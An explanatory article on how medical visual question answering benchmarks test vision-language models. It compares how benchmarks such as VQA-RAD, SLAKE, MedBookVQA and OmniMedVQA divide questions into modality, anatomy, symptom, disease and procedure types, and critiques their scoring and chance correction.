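# Evaluating vision-language models on medical images: modality, anatomy, symptom, disease and procedure questions

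## Medical images and the questions put to a model about them

Medical visual question answering (VQA) is a test format in which an AI model gets a medical image and a written question and answers in text. The image might be a chest X-ray, one slice of a brain scan, a photograph of a rash or a microscope image of stained tissue. The models tested are vision-language models, which accept both images and text. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (Kalpélbé, Adaambiik and Peng, 2025) describes medical models of this kind as combining scans and pathology slides with clinical text such as reports and physicians' notes.

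A benchmark is a large set of such questions with an answer key. Many medical benchmarks group their questions by subject and score each group separately. The subject may be the technique that made the image, the body part, the visible abnormality, the disease behind it, or the operation under way. Whether these scores measure separate skills depends first on what the model receives and what each question requires.

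### From pixels to an answer

*Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the three parts that most vision-language models have. An image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers that represent visual features. A connector, also called a projector or adapter, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer.

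The system in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025), for example, takes a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels. The encoder divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide, which makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches, and outputs 384 numbers for each. The language model, GPT-2, represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as 768 numbers, so the connector maps each list of 384 to a list of 768. The X-ray becomes 1,024 visual tokens, which are in effect extra words in the input. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step its input consists of the visual tokens, the written prompt and whatever it has produced so far. *CWCD* (2026) describes this scheme formally.

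*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three types of connector: projection, as in the X-ray system; trained queries that extract and compress the visual features; and designs that feed the image into several layers of the language model. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) describes a recent medical model that uses projection. The designs of some commercial models are not public. For example, *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder.

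Processing can remove detail from a medical image before the language model receives it. MedGemma, an open medical model from Google Research and Google DeepMind, resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and converts it into 256 tokens, so each token represents an average area of 56 by 56 pixels, and a tiny fracture line may be lost. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the developers also make three versions of each CT image, with brightness ranges chosen for bone and lung, for soft tissue and for brain, and combine them as the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. The model accepts only two-dimensional images, whereas a CT or MRI examination is a stack of many slices, so the model cannot find a tumour that appears only in a slice it did not receive.

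The language model also has medical knowledge from its training text, so it can sometimes pick the right option without the image. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, which is a model's accuracy when it gets the question and options but no image.

### Modality, plane and protocol

The imaging modality is the technique used to make the image. X-ray imaging sends a beam through the body onto a detector and produces a flat image in which bone is white. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes cross-sections from them. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio pulses to detect signals from hydrogen, mostly in water and fat, and shows soft tissues with good contrast. Ultrasound builds an image from the echoes of high-frequency sound. Nuclear imaging, which includes positron emission tomography (PET), maps where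 a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Endoscopy puts a camera inside the body, and microscopy magnifies cells or thin, stained slices of tissue.

Medical images also include ordinary photographs. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a benchmark of 1,534 questions from Korean medical licensing examinations, 28.7% of the images are X-rays, 27.1% are clinical photographs and diagrams, and 16.4% are CT scans. Another 8.0% are electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity and don't show a body part.

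Images from the same modality differ by plane or view. An axial slice cuts the body horizontally, a coronal slice separates front from back, and a sagittal slice separates left from right. Plain X-rays differ by view, such as frontal or from the side.

Medical images also differ by acquisition protocol, meaning the settings used on the machine, with the best-known examples coming from MRI. Fat is bright and watery fluid is dark on a T1-weighted image, while the fluid is bright on a T2-weighted image. A third setting, FLAIR, suppresses the signal from free fluid so that damaged tissue next to it stands out. Doctors may also inject a contrast agent, which brightens some tissues on T1-weighted images.

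Benchmarks differ in where they draw the line between modality and protocol. *Med-CMR* (2025) sorts its images into 12 modalities. *MedBookVQA* (Yip, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 5,000 questions about figures from open-access medical books, uses 42, and one of its prompts lists FLAIR as a separate image type alongside MRI. The sample modality questions in *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (2025) include "Is this an MRI?" and a question on whether an image is T1-weighted, T2-weighted or FLAIR. The second is much harder, so a modality score means little unless the reader knows which kind of question it is based on.

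### Findings, diseases and the word "symptom"

A finding is an abnormality that an image shows, and a disease is the condition that explains it. *How Good LLMs Are at Answering Bangla Medical Visual Questions?* (2026) lists the two separately in its example metadata for an X-ray: the organ is the lung, the abnormality is a nodule, the position is the upper lobe of the right lung, and the condition is malignancy. A nodule is a small rounded spot. Both cancer and old infections can cause one, so concluding that a nodule is malignant takes medical knowledge and often further tests.

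Sometimes the step from finding to disease is much shorter. *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample report on an injured elbow. The descriptive part records a fracture line through the joint surface of the radial head (the top of one forearm bone) with a gap of less than 2 mm. The diagnosis under "Impression", where a radiologist states the conclusion, is a non-displaced fracture of Mason type I, which adds little to the finding beyond its proper name and grade.

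In medicine, a symptom is something the patient feels and reports, such as a headache, but in benchmark names the word usually means something else. Yip and colleagues define their "symptom diagnosis" questions as asking for the abnormality in the image, including its description or position, so these are questions about findings. Other labels are just as loose. The MedGemma report lists pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and an enlarged heart among "conditions", though each is a finding with several possible causes. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) sorts questions by keyword and puts "disease", "abnormal" and "finding" into one diagnosis category. Comparing "diagnosis" scores across benchmarks therefore requires first checking how each benchmark defines the term.

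### How a multiple-choice item comes about

A multiple-choice item consists of an image, a question (the stem), one correct option and several wrong ones (the distractors). In a good item, the stem is self-contained and the options are parallel in form and mutually exclusive. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds these requirements into its item generator.

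Few teams can afford to have doctors write thousands of questions. For MedBookVQA, Yip and colleagues gave a vision-language model each figure with its caption and the sentences that mention it, and had the model write up to six questions with short answers. They drew 10,000 of these at random. A second model wrote three distractors for each question, with instructions to make them wrong but challenging and similar to the correct answer in length and structure. The instructions ruled out swapping left for right, or using "MRI" as a wrong answer when the correct one was "T1 MRI". For anatomy questions, they also ruled out any structure that appears in the image. Filtering then removed 2,065 unsuitable items, 355 that a language model classified as answerable without the image, and 609 that failed a manual check. The team took 1,000 items of each of its five question types from the remaining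 6,971. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have not thoroughly verified the data, so some of the answers marked correct are probably wrong.

Distractors can also be drawn at random. For a skin test in the MedGemma report, Google's researchers put the correct condition alongside three others drawn this way from a list of 136. These will often look nothing like the rash in the photograph, so although both methods give four options, the random draw is likely to give the easier test.

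### One brain scan and one photograph

Suppose the image is a single T1-weighted axial MRI slice through the upper part of the brain, taken after an injection of contrast agent. One frontal lobe contains a mass with a thick, irregular bright rim and a dark centre. The table gives one invented question of each kind, with the correct option first. The last row uses a different image, an operating-room photograph of gloved hands holding a curved needle at the edge of a wound.

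| Kind of question | Question | Options | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | Which technique produced this image? | MRI; CT; ultrasound; PET | The look of the whole picture: the hard bone of the skull is dark, where CT would make it bright white |
| Anatomy | Which part of the brain's ventricular system is visible? | Lateral ventricle; third ventricle; fourth ventricle; cerebral aqueduct | The shape and place of the fluid spaces, and the height of the slice |
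| Symptom | What abnormality does the frontal lobe show? | Mass with a bright rim; mass of even brightness; dark wedge without a rim; scattered bright spots | The brightness and outline of the abnormal area against the tissue around it |
| Disease | Which condition best explains the abnormality? | Glioblastoma; meningioma; hydrocephalus; chronic subdural haematoma | The finding, plus knowledge of which diseases produce it |
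| Procedure | Which step of the operation is under way? | Closing the wound; making the first incision; sealing a vessel; inserting a drain | The instruments, and what they are doing to the tissue |

The modality question is the most artificial of the five. *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that no doctor needs to ask about the modality or the organ, because the hospital's study record already states both. Symptom questions can overlap with anatomy questions. "In which lobe does the mass lie?" is a symptom question under Yip and colleagues' definition because it asks for the position of an abnormality, but its answer is the name of a body part.

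With the options in the table, the disease item is fairly easy. A meningioma usually grows from the membranes around the brain and brightens evenly, and neither of the other two distractors is a mass inside the brain tissue. Adding "brain abscess" and "metastasis" (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere) would make the item harder, because both can also produce a mass with a bright rim. A doctor would want other MRI sequences, the patient's history and perhaps a biopsy before choosing. If the item writer took "glioblastoma" from a caption, that diagnosis may itself have come from a biopsy. The answer key would then be correct, but the image alone would not establish it, and a wrong answer would be weak evidence of how well the model interprets images.

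The MRI slice supports questions about modality, anatomy, symptom and disease, but it shows no operation, so procedure questions need a different kind of image. If a model does worse on procedure questions than on anatomy questions, the difference may come from the questions or from the images.

### Scoring, and what guessing is worth

The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the model picks the correct option. To calculate it, evaluators must extract the chosen option from the model's text. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, told twelve models to put the chosen letter in square brackets and extracted it with a pattern-matching rule. At most 4.8% of the answers did not follow the format. For those, the researchers used a second language model, which identified the intended option correctly in 95% of 130 cases that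 they checked by hand. They also shuffled the options, because a model may tend to pick a certain position in the list regardless of which option is there.

Some tests require free-text answers rather than a choice among options. The MedGemma report scores such answers on two radiology benchmarks by F1, which measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. Because F1 allows partial credit, an F1 of 60% is not equivalent to an accuracy of 60%.

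Accuracy needs a zero point. Chance level is the accuracy to expect from random guessing: 1/k for an item with k options, so 50% for yes/no questions and 25% for four options. Imagine that a model has the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy will be p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives the standard correction, which *AesTest* (2025), a benchmark of aesthetic judgement, states in this form:

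corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, an accuracy of 62.5% corrected for guessing is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 50%. *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark, uses an equivalent rule that adds one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. Five right and three wrong answers to eight four-option questions score 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4 points out of 8, which is also 50%.

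Without the correction for chance, scores on items with different numbers of options are not comparable, as Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MuseBench*, a test on film and the other arts. A raw score of 60% corrects to 20% on yes/no questions, 47% with four options, 50% with five and 55% with nine. The MedGemma report alone includes tests with four options, with five, and with between four and nine. If a benchmark asked about modality in yes/no form and about disease with five options, equal raw scores would hide a much higher corrected score on disease. The problem does not arise within MedBookVQA, because every item has four options. The items that Fazla and colleagues used have between two and five options, and their models scored from 33.9% to 47.0%. Comparing those scores with chance requires averaging 1/k over the items, where k is the number of options for each item.

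An uneven answer key also raises the chance level. PMC-VQA is a benchmark built from figures in journal articles. According to the count in *LiteMedCoT-VL*, the correct answer is B in 638 of PMC-VQA's 2,000 test items and D in 315, so a program that always answers B scores 31.9%. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which concerns language models in general, defines chance level as the accuracy of the best constant answer. By that standard, a score of 62.5% on PMC-VQA becomes about 45% when rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

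The correction also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options, which is rarely quite true. A model that can rule out two distractors out of four options and guesses between the other two gets 50% right, and the formula turns this into 33%, although the model never knew the full answer. The formula also doesn't adjust for how tempting the distractors are, so the brain-scan item with hydrocephalus among its options and the one with an abscess have the same chance level of 25%.

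## Five kinds of question and the reasons for separating them

### From eleven types to five

In radiology, these categories started with VQA-RAD, a set of 3,515 questions about 315 images. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, had fifteen clinical trainees look at scans of the head, chest and abdomen and write questions as if to a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone. The team then sorted the questions into eleven types: modality, plane, organ system, abnormality, presence of an object or condition, position, colour, size, other attributes, counting, and a category for everything else. Presence questions were the most common, at 36% of the freely written ones.

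VQA-RAD has no disease or procedure type. A question about an infarction (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply) counts as a presence question. The trainees asked about position more often for the head, where structures have fixed places, than for the abdomen, and they asked about size most often for chest X-rays. Question type is therefore correlated with body part, so a model that has trouble with chest X-rays will also tend to look weak on size questions.

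Ben Abacha, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *VQA-Med*, cut the list to four categories (modality, plane, organ system and abnormality) for a challenge at ImageCLEF, a yearly competition in image analysis. They call these the most frequent categories in VQA-RAD, although presence questions outnumbered every other type there. They probably chose the four partly for convenience, since they generated their 15,292 questions automatically from an archive of teaching cases whose records already listed details such as modality and plane. Modality questions had 36 possible answers, plane questions 16 and organ questions ten, while abnormality questions took free text. Of the 36 modality labels, 17 are kinds of MRI image, so the category also covers protocol. The next year's question-answering task kept only the abnormality questions, as Ben Abacha, Datla and colleagues report in *Overview of the VQA-Med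 Task at ImageCLEF 2020*.

Existing labels still affect which images get questions in each category. *MedAD-R1* (2026) generated 38,422 questions each on modality and anatomy, covering all its images, but generated disease questions only for images from the three sources that supplied disease labels.

*SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) added questions that require medical knowledge. Doctors wrote its roughly 14,000 questions, in English and Chinese, about 642 CT, MRI and X-ray images. The questions fall into ten content types. Nine concern the picture: plane, modality, position, organ, abnormality, colour, shape, size and a type listed as "Quality" in the paper but as "quantity" in the data description from EvalScope, a model-testing toolkit. The tenth type requires a fact from outside the image, such as what an organ does or how to treat a disease.

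*Multimodal ChatGPT for Medical Applications* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. It used eight question types for radiology and eight for pathology, the study of diseased tissue and cells. Both lists separate "disease diagnosis" from "lesion and abnormality detection". The study's definitions are more useful than its scores by type. Only five of its 56 radiology questions ask for a disease, so one more correct answer would raise that score by 20 percentage points.

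Later lists vary widely in length. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has five question types, *MedRCube* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has eight, and *M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 13. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) has 14 labels for question data, and *MME-Survey* (2024) lists 18 clinical tasks in the benchmark GMAI-MMBench. The table compares some of these schemes with the five types that Yip and colleagues chose for MedBookVQA.

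| Scheme | Modality | Anatomy | Symptom | Disease | Procedure | No place among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, VQA-RAD | Modality | Organ system; presence of normal structures | Abnormality; presence of lesions | Presence of conditions | None | Plane; counting |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues, VQA-Med 2019 | Modality, with protocol and contrast | Organ system | Abnormality | Abnormality | None | Plane |
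| Liu and colleagues, SLAKE | Modality | Organ | Abnormality | No separate type | None | Plane; outside knowledge |
| Yan and colleagues, radiology list | Modality recognition | Structural identification | Lesion and abnormality detection; imaging features | Disease diagnosis | None | Technical details |
| Hu and colleagues, OmniMedVQA | Modality recognition | Anatomy identification | None | Disease diagnosis | None | Lesion grading; other attributes |
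| Bao and colleagues, MedRCube | Modality; protocol | Organ recognition | Abnormality diagnosis | Disease diagnosis | None | View; locating a region; severity |
| Jiang and colleagues, M3CoTBench | Examination type | Recognition, in part | Recognition, in part | Diagnosis | None | Image quality; counting; grading; cause; prediction |
| *Aloe-Vision* | Modality ID | Anatomy ID | Abnormality detection | Diagnosis | Procedural explanation | Severity; prognosis; cause; comparison |

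Questions about position, colour, shape and size have no fixed column, because "Where is the liver?" belongs under anatomy and "Where is the mass?" under symptom. Modality and anatomy appear in every row. Only *Aloe-Vision* has a counterpart to procedure questions. MedBookVQA's list omits severity, which matters a great deal in treatment. The word "symptom" is ambiguous here too. M3CoTBench has a task with that name, but it probably concerns what the patient feels, since Jiang and colleagues mention associated symptoms as part of the analysis that follows a diagnosis.

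### What each kind of question tests

A modality question is about the image as a whole. The grain of an ultrasound image or the colours of stained tissue usually reveal the modality, so a model needs little medical knowledge beyond the names of the techniques. Protocol is harder to identify. T1- and T2-weighted MRI slices, for example, show the same anatomy and differ mainly in the relative brightness of fluid and tissue. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, identified the modality in 91.4% of MedRCube's items but the protocol in 30.6%, where random guessing scored 24.6%. None of the 33 models that Bao and colleagues tested scored above 40.7% on protocol.

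The most common problem with modality questions is that a model can use information unrelated to how the tissue looks. Yip and colleagues removed items in which the answer was printed on the figure, since a model could read it. Image dimensions may also help a model answer. *Leveraging Medical Visual Question Answering with Supporting Facts* (Kornuta, Rajan and colleagues, 2019) describes IBM's entry to the 2019 challenge. After studying the dataset, the team gave its model the width and height of each image as an extra input.

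Anatomy questions range from the body region (is this the chest?) to the organ to a named structure and its side. Answering them requires recognizing shape and position relative to landmarks, and knowing the kind of anatomy found in an atlas. *Medical-Checklist* (2026), a benchmark built from medical terms in image captions, divides anatomy into body parts, body systems, body regions, and spaces or junctions, with a further category for spatial concepts. Precision matters in scoring, and for the question "which lobe is the lesion in?", Lau and colleagues gave half a point for "right lung" when the answer was "right upper lobe".

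Telling left from right is a separate difficulty, because a frontal chest X-ray or an axial slice normally shows the patient's right on the left of the picture. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4V needed hints about orientation to locate things correctly. MedBookVQA's instructions exclude left-right swaps from the wrong answer options, so it can reveal little about this weakness. A model can also name the body part from the modality alone, without recognising any structure in the image, when the modality is specific to one part, as a mammogram is to the breast and a fundus photograph is to the back of the eye.

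Symptom questions usually depend on local evidence, such as a patch that is brighter, darker or shaped differently from the tissue around it. Answering them mostly requires knowing what normal looks like, including harmless variation. Some benchmarks require the model to describe or locate an abnormality, while others only require it to detect whether there is one. These are different tasks, because someone can notice that a lung looks wrong without being able to describe the problem. "What is most alarming about this ultrasound?", a sample question from the 2019 challenge, presupposes that something is wrong.

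Presence questions have the opposite problem, because a model can score well by always giving the same answer. On VQA-RAD's yes/no and other closed abnormality questions, answering "no" every time scored 58.3%. Arrows and circles on the images are another problem because they show where the abnormality is. Lau and colleagues chose images without such markings, and Yan and colleagues noted that GPT-4V sometimes gave the markings too much weight.

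A disease question adds a step from the finding to its cause. Yan and colleagues mention cells lined up like a fence around dead tissue, a pattern characteristic of glioblastoma, a malignant brain tumour. A model has to see the pattern and connect it with the tumour. When the pattern is less specific, the image often lacks the facts needed to decide between candidate diseases. A model can also be right by guessing a common disease. Meningioma and glioblastoma were the most frequent disease names among the abnormality answers in the 2019 challenge's training data, so a model that recognised a brain scan and guessed one of the two would sometimes be right without having found the tumour.

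Yip and colleagues define procedure questions as those about surgical actions, techniques, steps and workflows, tools, treatment and the positioning of the patient. The cues are instruments, hands and the state of the tissue. Identifying a pair of forceps or seeing that a patient lies face down is close to ordinary object recognition. Naming the step of an operation takes knowledge of the sequence, and a still photograph doesn't show what happened just before and after. A needle halfway through the skin looks much the same at the first stitch as at the last. The scoping review *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* excluded surgical studies because they rely on reasoning about time and procedure that differs from radiology. Inferring the step from the instrument works only when surgeons use that instrument for one step. A procedure score that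 averages over tools, steps and positions is hard to interpret.

### Whether the types need different information

Hu and colleagues write that each of their question types can evaluate one specific capability. The simplest argument for this is that the types require different information. Modality questions require the whole image, questions about many findings require a small region of it, and questions about many diseases require facts from outside the image.

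The 2019 challenge seems to support it. The winning team scored 80.8% on modality, 76.8% on plane, 73.6% on organ system and 18.4% on abnormality. (The organisers divided each published category score by four so that the four would add up to the total; the figures here undo that division.) But the categories also differed in the form of their answers. An abnormality answer had to match the key exactly, so even a good reader of scans would lose points for writing "brain tumour" where the key had "meningioma". Kornuta and colleagues counted 1,483 different answers among the 3,082 training examples in that category, compared with ten for organ questions.

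VQA-RAD gives a better idea of how much the question format matters. Lau and colleagues trained an image-question network on their data and scored it separately on open questions and closed ones, which are mostly yes/no. It got 78.6% for modality and 0% for abnormality on open questions, but 60.0% for modality and 79.2% for abnormality on closed ones. Because the order of the two types reversed with the format, comparing types makes sense only when the format is the same.

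The argument would also justify more than five types. If questions should be separated because they require different information, then modality and protocol need separating at least as much as anatomy and symptom do, and so do surgical tools and surgical steps. Some information is also shared between types. Kornuta and colleagues point out that modality, plane and organ together narrow down the possible diseases, so a disease answer can draw on the same evidence as the easier questions. Five types is a reasonable number for a table of results, but nothing in the images requires exactly five.

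### The order in which a doctor reads

In several benchmarks, the questions form a series of steps. Yan and colleagues treat recognising the modality as the basis for later assessments, and say that diagnosis requires an understanding of modality, objects, position and size. Bao and colleagues use three levels: perception (modality, view and protocol), "semantics" (organs and regions) and "cognition" (abnormality, disease and severity). They want to detect when a model gives the right diagnosis but fails to recognise that the image is an MRI scan.

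Jiang and colleagues interviewed clinicians, radiologists and ultrasound specialists from five hospitals about this order. Most described the same routine: identify the type of image, observe its main features, draw a conclusion, then consider causes or treatment. Some said that intuition may suggest a diagnosis first, which they then check against the features. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that their four steps are both sufficient and necessary for medical reasoning is too strong, because a doctor who starts from a hunch hasn't followed the steps in order, and people's accounts of how they think are weak evidence of how they actually do.

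The proposed orders also differ in where they place anatomy. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places organs before lesions, whereas Jiang and colleagues put the organ or tissue in the same step as the disease, after the visual features. Identifying the modality is also doubtful as a first step, since a radiologist usually knows it from the study record before looking at the image.

If the steps also described how models work, accuracy should fall from level to level. Bao and colleagues report that it does. Their own figures are less tidy. Lingshu-32B, the model with the highest overall score, got these results:

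| Level | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Modality | 90.3% |
| Perception | View or plane | 53.7% |
| Perception | Protocol | 37.0% |
| Semantics | Organ | 84.7% |
| Semantics | Locating a region | 49.9% |
| Cognition | Disease | 65.8% |
| Cognition | Abnormality | 40.5% |
| Cognition | Severity | 35.0% |

The simple average is 60% for perception, 67% for semantics and 47% for cognition. Scores differ much more within levels than between them, and the model did far better on diseases than on abnormalities, which are supposed to come first. Some of this may come from the questions themselves, since Bao and colleagues produced distractors for disease and abnormality questions by different methods. A single number can also be very misleading. In their results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 90.4% on modality but 1.7% on view, where random guessing scores 23.7%.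 A model that merely lacked the skill would score near chance, so the 1.7% must come from a systematic error or unusable answers.

Kornuta and colleagues tried to build the order into a model. Their network first produced representations for modality, plane and organ, then passed them to the part that answered abnormality questions. On validation data its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for a network that had a single classifier. But the new network also had a separate classifier for each kind of question, so the order may not explain all of the gain. On the challenge's test set it scored 4% on abnormality, well below the winner's 18.4%. Kornuta and colleagues attribute their overall drop partly to answers that had not occurred in the training data, which is plausible, but the result is weak evidence that getting the early steps right helps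 a model get the later ones right.

The order is sensible for reporting results and gives a useful definition of a suspicious answer, but it is poor evidence that a model must pass through the same stages.

### Different failures, different remedies

Separate scores for each question type help a developer choose how to improve a model, because different errors need different fixes and a single total doesn't show which errors the model makes. If the model mistakes CT for MRI, the hospital can supply the modality from its records. If the model can't find the liver, it may need training images with the organs outlined. If it detects the mass but names the wrong disease, it may need medical knowledge or the patient's history.

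SLAKE provides the most direct test, because Liu and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each kind of failure, and each helped with the questions it was meant for. For English questions that needed only the image, they trained an image encoder to mark organs and abnormalities pixel by pixel before using it for question answering, and accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.4%. For questions that needed outside knowledge, they instead connected the model to a knowledge graph, a store of short facts such as "kidney, belongs to, urinary system", and accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.3%.

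The evidence is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues do not report how the outlines affected knowledge questions or how the graph affected image questions, so either might have helped with both. The gains are also small. The test set has 260 knowledge questions across the two languages, so a gain of two points on the English ones is five questions at most. The networks were also older and trained for the task, and a current language model contains far more medical knowledge than a graph of about 5,000 facts.

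Zhou and colleagues suggest a related reason why some models do better on diagnosis than on lesions. Training images usually come with reports that give the final diagnosis but omit the lesion's location and appearance. If so, the remedy is to add descriptions of findings to the training data, and evaluators would find the problem only by scoring symptom and disease questions separately. But Zhou and colleagues infer this from the pattern of scores and did not retrain a model to check it.

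The best argument for separating the question types is that different fixes work on different errors, which can be true even if the skills aren't independent. However, SLAKE only supports a division in two, between seeing and knowing. No comparable experiment supports a division into exactly five.

### The case against the split

Many questions fit more than one type. The keyword categories in *LiteMedCoT-VL* allow several matches, so "Which finding on this CT scan of the left lobe suggests cancer?" would count under modality, anatomy and diagnosis. The scoping review's categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, with "diagnostic" and "non-diagnostic" questions as the main division. But the review lists closed-ended questions as non-diagnostic and questions about the presence of a condition as diagnostic, so "Is there a fracture?" fits both categories.

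Symptom and disease questions are the hardest to separate. For the 2019 challenge, Ben Abacha and colleagues used only cases in which the diagnosis had come from imaging. Two doctors who checked the test answers still corrected 8 of the 125 abnormality answers, mostly by replacing an inferred diagnosis with the problem visible in the image. Other answers in the same category kept the name of a disease. Bao and colleagues take names of findings from RadLex, a radiology vocabulary, and names of diseases from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. This makes the labels consistent, but some terms, such as "pleural effusion", appear in both.

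*MedEvo* (2026), which concerns medical reasoning in AI models, avoids part of the problem by labeling each question on four independent axes (modality, anatomy, disease and difficulty) instead of assigning it one exclusive type. A question about pneumonia on a chest X-ray then has a label on each axis, and nobody has to choose between them. The drawback is that the labels describe a question's subject but not its task, so "Is this an X-ray?" and "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" could have the same modality label.

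A different objection is that reading an image is one activity, and that we learn little about the whole by testing its parts. The questions in VQA-RAD are typically five to seven words long. Those in *KorMedMCQA-V*, which come from real licensing examinations, average 50 words because they describe a patient, and the candidate has to combine that description with one or more images. Cases in *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contain up to seven types of visual evidence. A model could do well on every short question and still fail to notice that a blood test makes the obvious reading of a scan unlikely. This is a good reason to add such cases to a benchmark, but a weaker reason to drop the short questions, because a wrong answer to a long case doesn't show whether the model misread the scan or ignored the blood test.

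The strongest objection to comparing scores across question types is that one image rarely determines one disease. Kornuta and colleagues observed that some abnormality questions may be impossible to answer from the image and the question alone. Suppose that, among patients whose scans look like a certain slice, 60% have a glioblastoma, 25% a metastasis and 15% an abscess, and that all three are among the options. The best possible answer is always "glioblastoma", and it is right 60% of the time. The highest expected accuracy on a set of disease questions is the probability of the most likely option, averaged over all the images. For modality questions, this maximum is close to 100%. A model that scored 95% on modality and 60% on disease might therefore have no weakness in diagnosis.

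If "metastasis" and "abscess" are not among the options, the same image is enough for a perfect score. Chen and colleagues address the problem another way, by testing separately whether a model can draw up a differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the case, and whether it can choose the final diagnosis. For a single image, asking for the list is often more reasonable.

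## Scores by question type on large benchmarks

The simplest way to compare the question types is to collect thousands of medical images, ask a model a question about each, and average its accuracy for each type. OmniMedVQA and MedBookVQA both do this, but their teams wrote the questions very differently, and their results by type also differ.

### OmniMedVQA in 2024

Hu and colleagues started from 73 classification datasets, in which every image has a label such as the name of a disease. They wrote question templates for each dataset and used the label as the answer. For example, the template for a dataset of cancer cells with three possible diseases asks for the specific diagnosis. Other templates ask about attributes such as the modality or the organ. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then reworded the questions and wrote the wrong options. The result was 127,995 items about 118,010 images.

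Disease questions make up 57% of the items, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on them. Modality and anatomy account for about 15% and 16%, "other biological attributes" for 10%, and lesion grading, which asks how severe an abnormality is, for only 2%. The score also depends heavily on RadImageNet, a large collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images that supplies 56,697 items (44%), according to Hu and colleagues' list of datasets. Another 9,785 items use infrared images of eyes. One sample question about these images asks whether the person is wearing glasses, which has little to do with medicine.

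Eight of the twelve models tested scored within five points of random guessing overall. The table shows the other four, which are the general-purpose models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and the medical models MedVInT and Med-Flamingo.

| Question type | Random guessing | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MedVInT | Med-Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 25.0% | 57.5% | 70.6% | 59.8% | 28.7% |
| Anatomy | 25.8% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 41.4% | 25.3% |
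| Disease | 28.4% | 46.2% | 33.6% | 36.8% | 41.5% |
| Lesion grading | 25.4% | 30.5% | 54.6% | 15.5% | 31.3% |
| Other attributes | 37.5% | 73.5% | 48.2% | 46.8% | 35.3% |
| Overall | 28.3% | 50.7% | 42.5% | 41.5% | 36.2% |

Chance levels differ between question types because the items have between two and four options. The 37.5% chance level for "other attributes" is consistent with half of those items being yes/no questions and the rest having four options. These differences affect comparisons of raw scores across columns. For example, BLIP-2 beat chance by 36 points on other attributes and by 18 on disease.

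The lowest-scoring question type was anatomy for five of the twelve models, disease for four, lesion grading for two and modality for one. Med-Flamingo's results were especially strange, because it scored well above chance on disease questions but at about chance on anatomy questions.

The scoring method explains some of this. Many of these models could not reliably answer in the required form, so Hu and colleagues scored them in two ways. The figures in the table come from matching the model's written answer to the option with the most similar wording. The other method selected the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. With that method, Med-Flamingo's disease score fell from 41.5% to 26.1%, below chance. BLIP-2 rose from 49.2% to 64.8% on anatomy but fell from 46.2% to 23.2% on disease, and mPLUG-Owl rose from 38.5% to 77.0% on lesion grading. The models and images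 were the same both times, so these changes can't reflect a difference in medical skill. The 2024 scores are useful as history, but they are poor evidence about which types of questions are hard for models.

### What a score of 95.54% still measures

In November 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that its medical model Sage-Med-Preview scored 95.54% on OmniMedVQA (Hu, Tang and colleagues, *Sage-Med*, 2026). Corrected for chance, the score is 94%, compared with 31% for BLIP-2, the best model of 2024.

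An overall score this high implies a minimum score on some question types. If the test included all 127,995 items, the model made about 5,700 mistakes. Even if all of those mistakes were on disease questions, the model would still have answered 92% of the disease questions correctly. The minimum is lower for anatomy (72%) and modality (71%) because those types have fewer items. For lesion grading the minimum is zero, since a model could get all 2,621 grading items wrong and still score 98% overall.

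Many of the items also seem easy. One of the samples that Hu and colleagues show asks for the modality of a chest X-ray, and the wrong options are a blood test, ultrasound and MRI. Another asks what a brain scan depicts. The options are a brain MRI with a tumour, a colonoscopy image without polyps, a PET scan of normal lungs and a normal chest X-ray, so a model that recognises a brain MRI can answer correctly without finding the tumour. A third asks whether an image shows an abnormality. Three of its four options express doubt, so "No, It's normal" stands out as the only definite answer.

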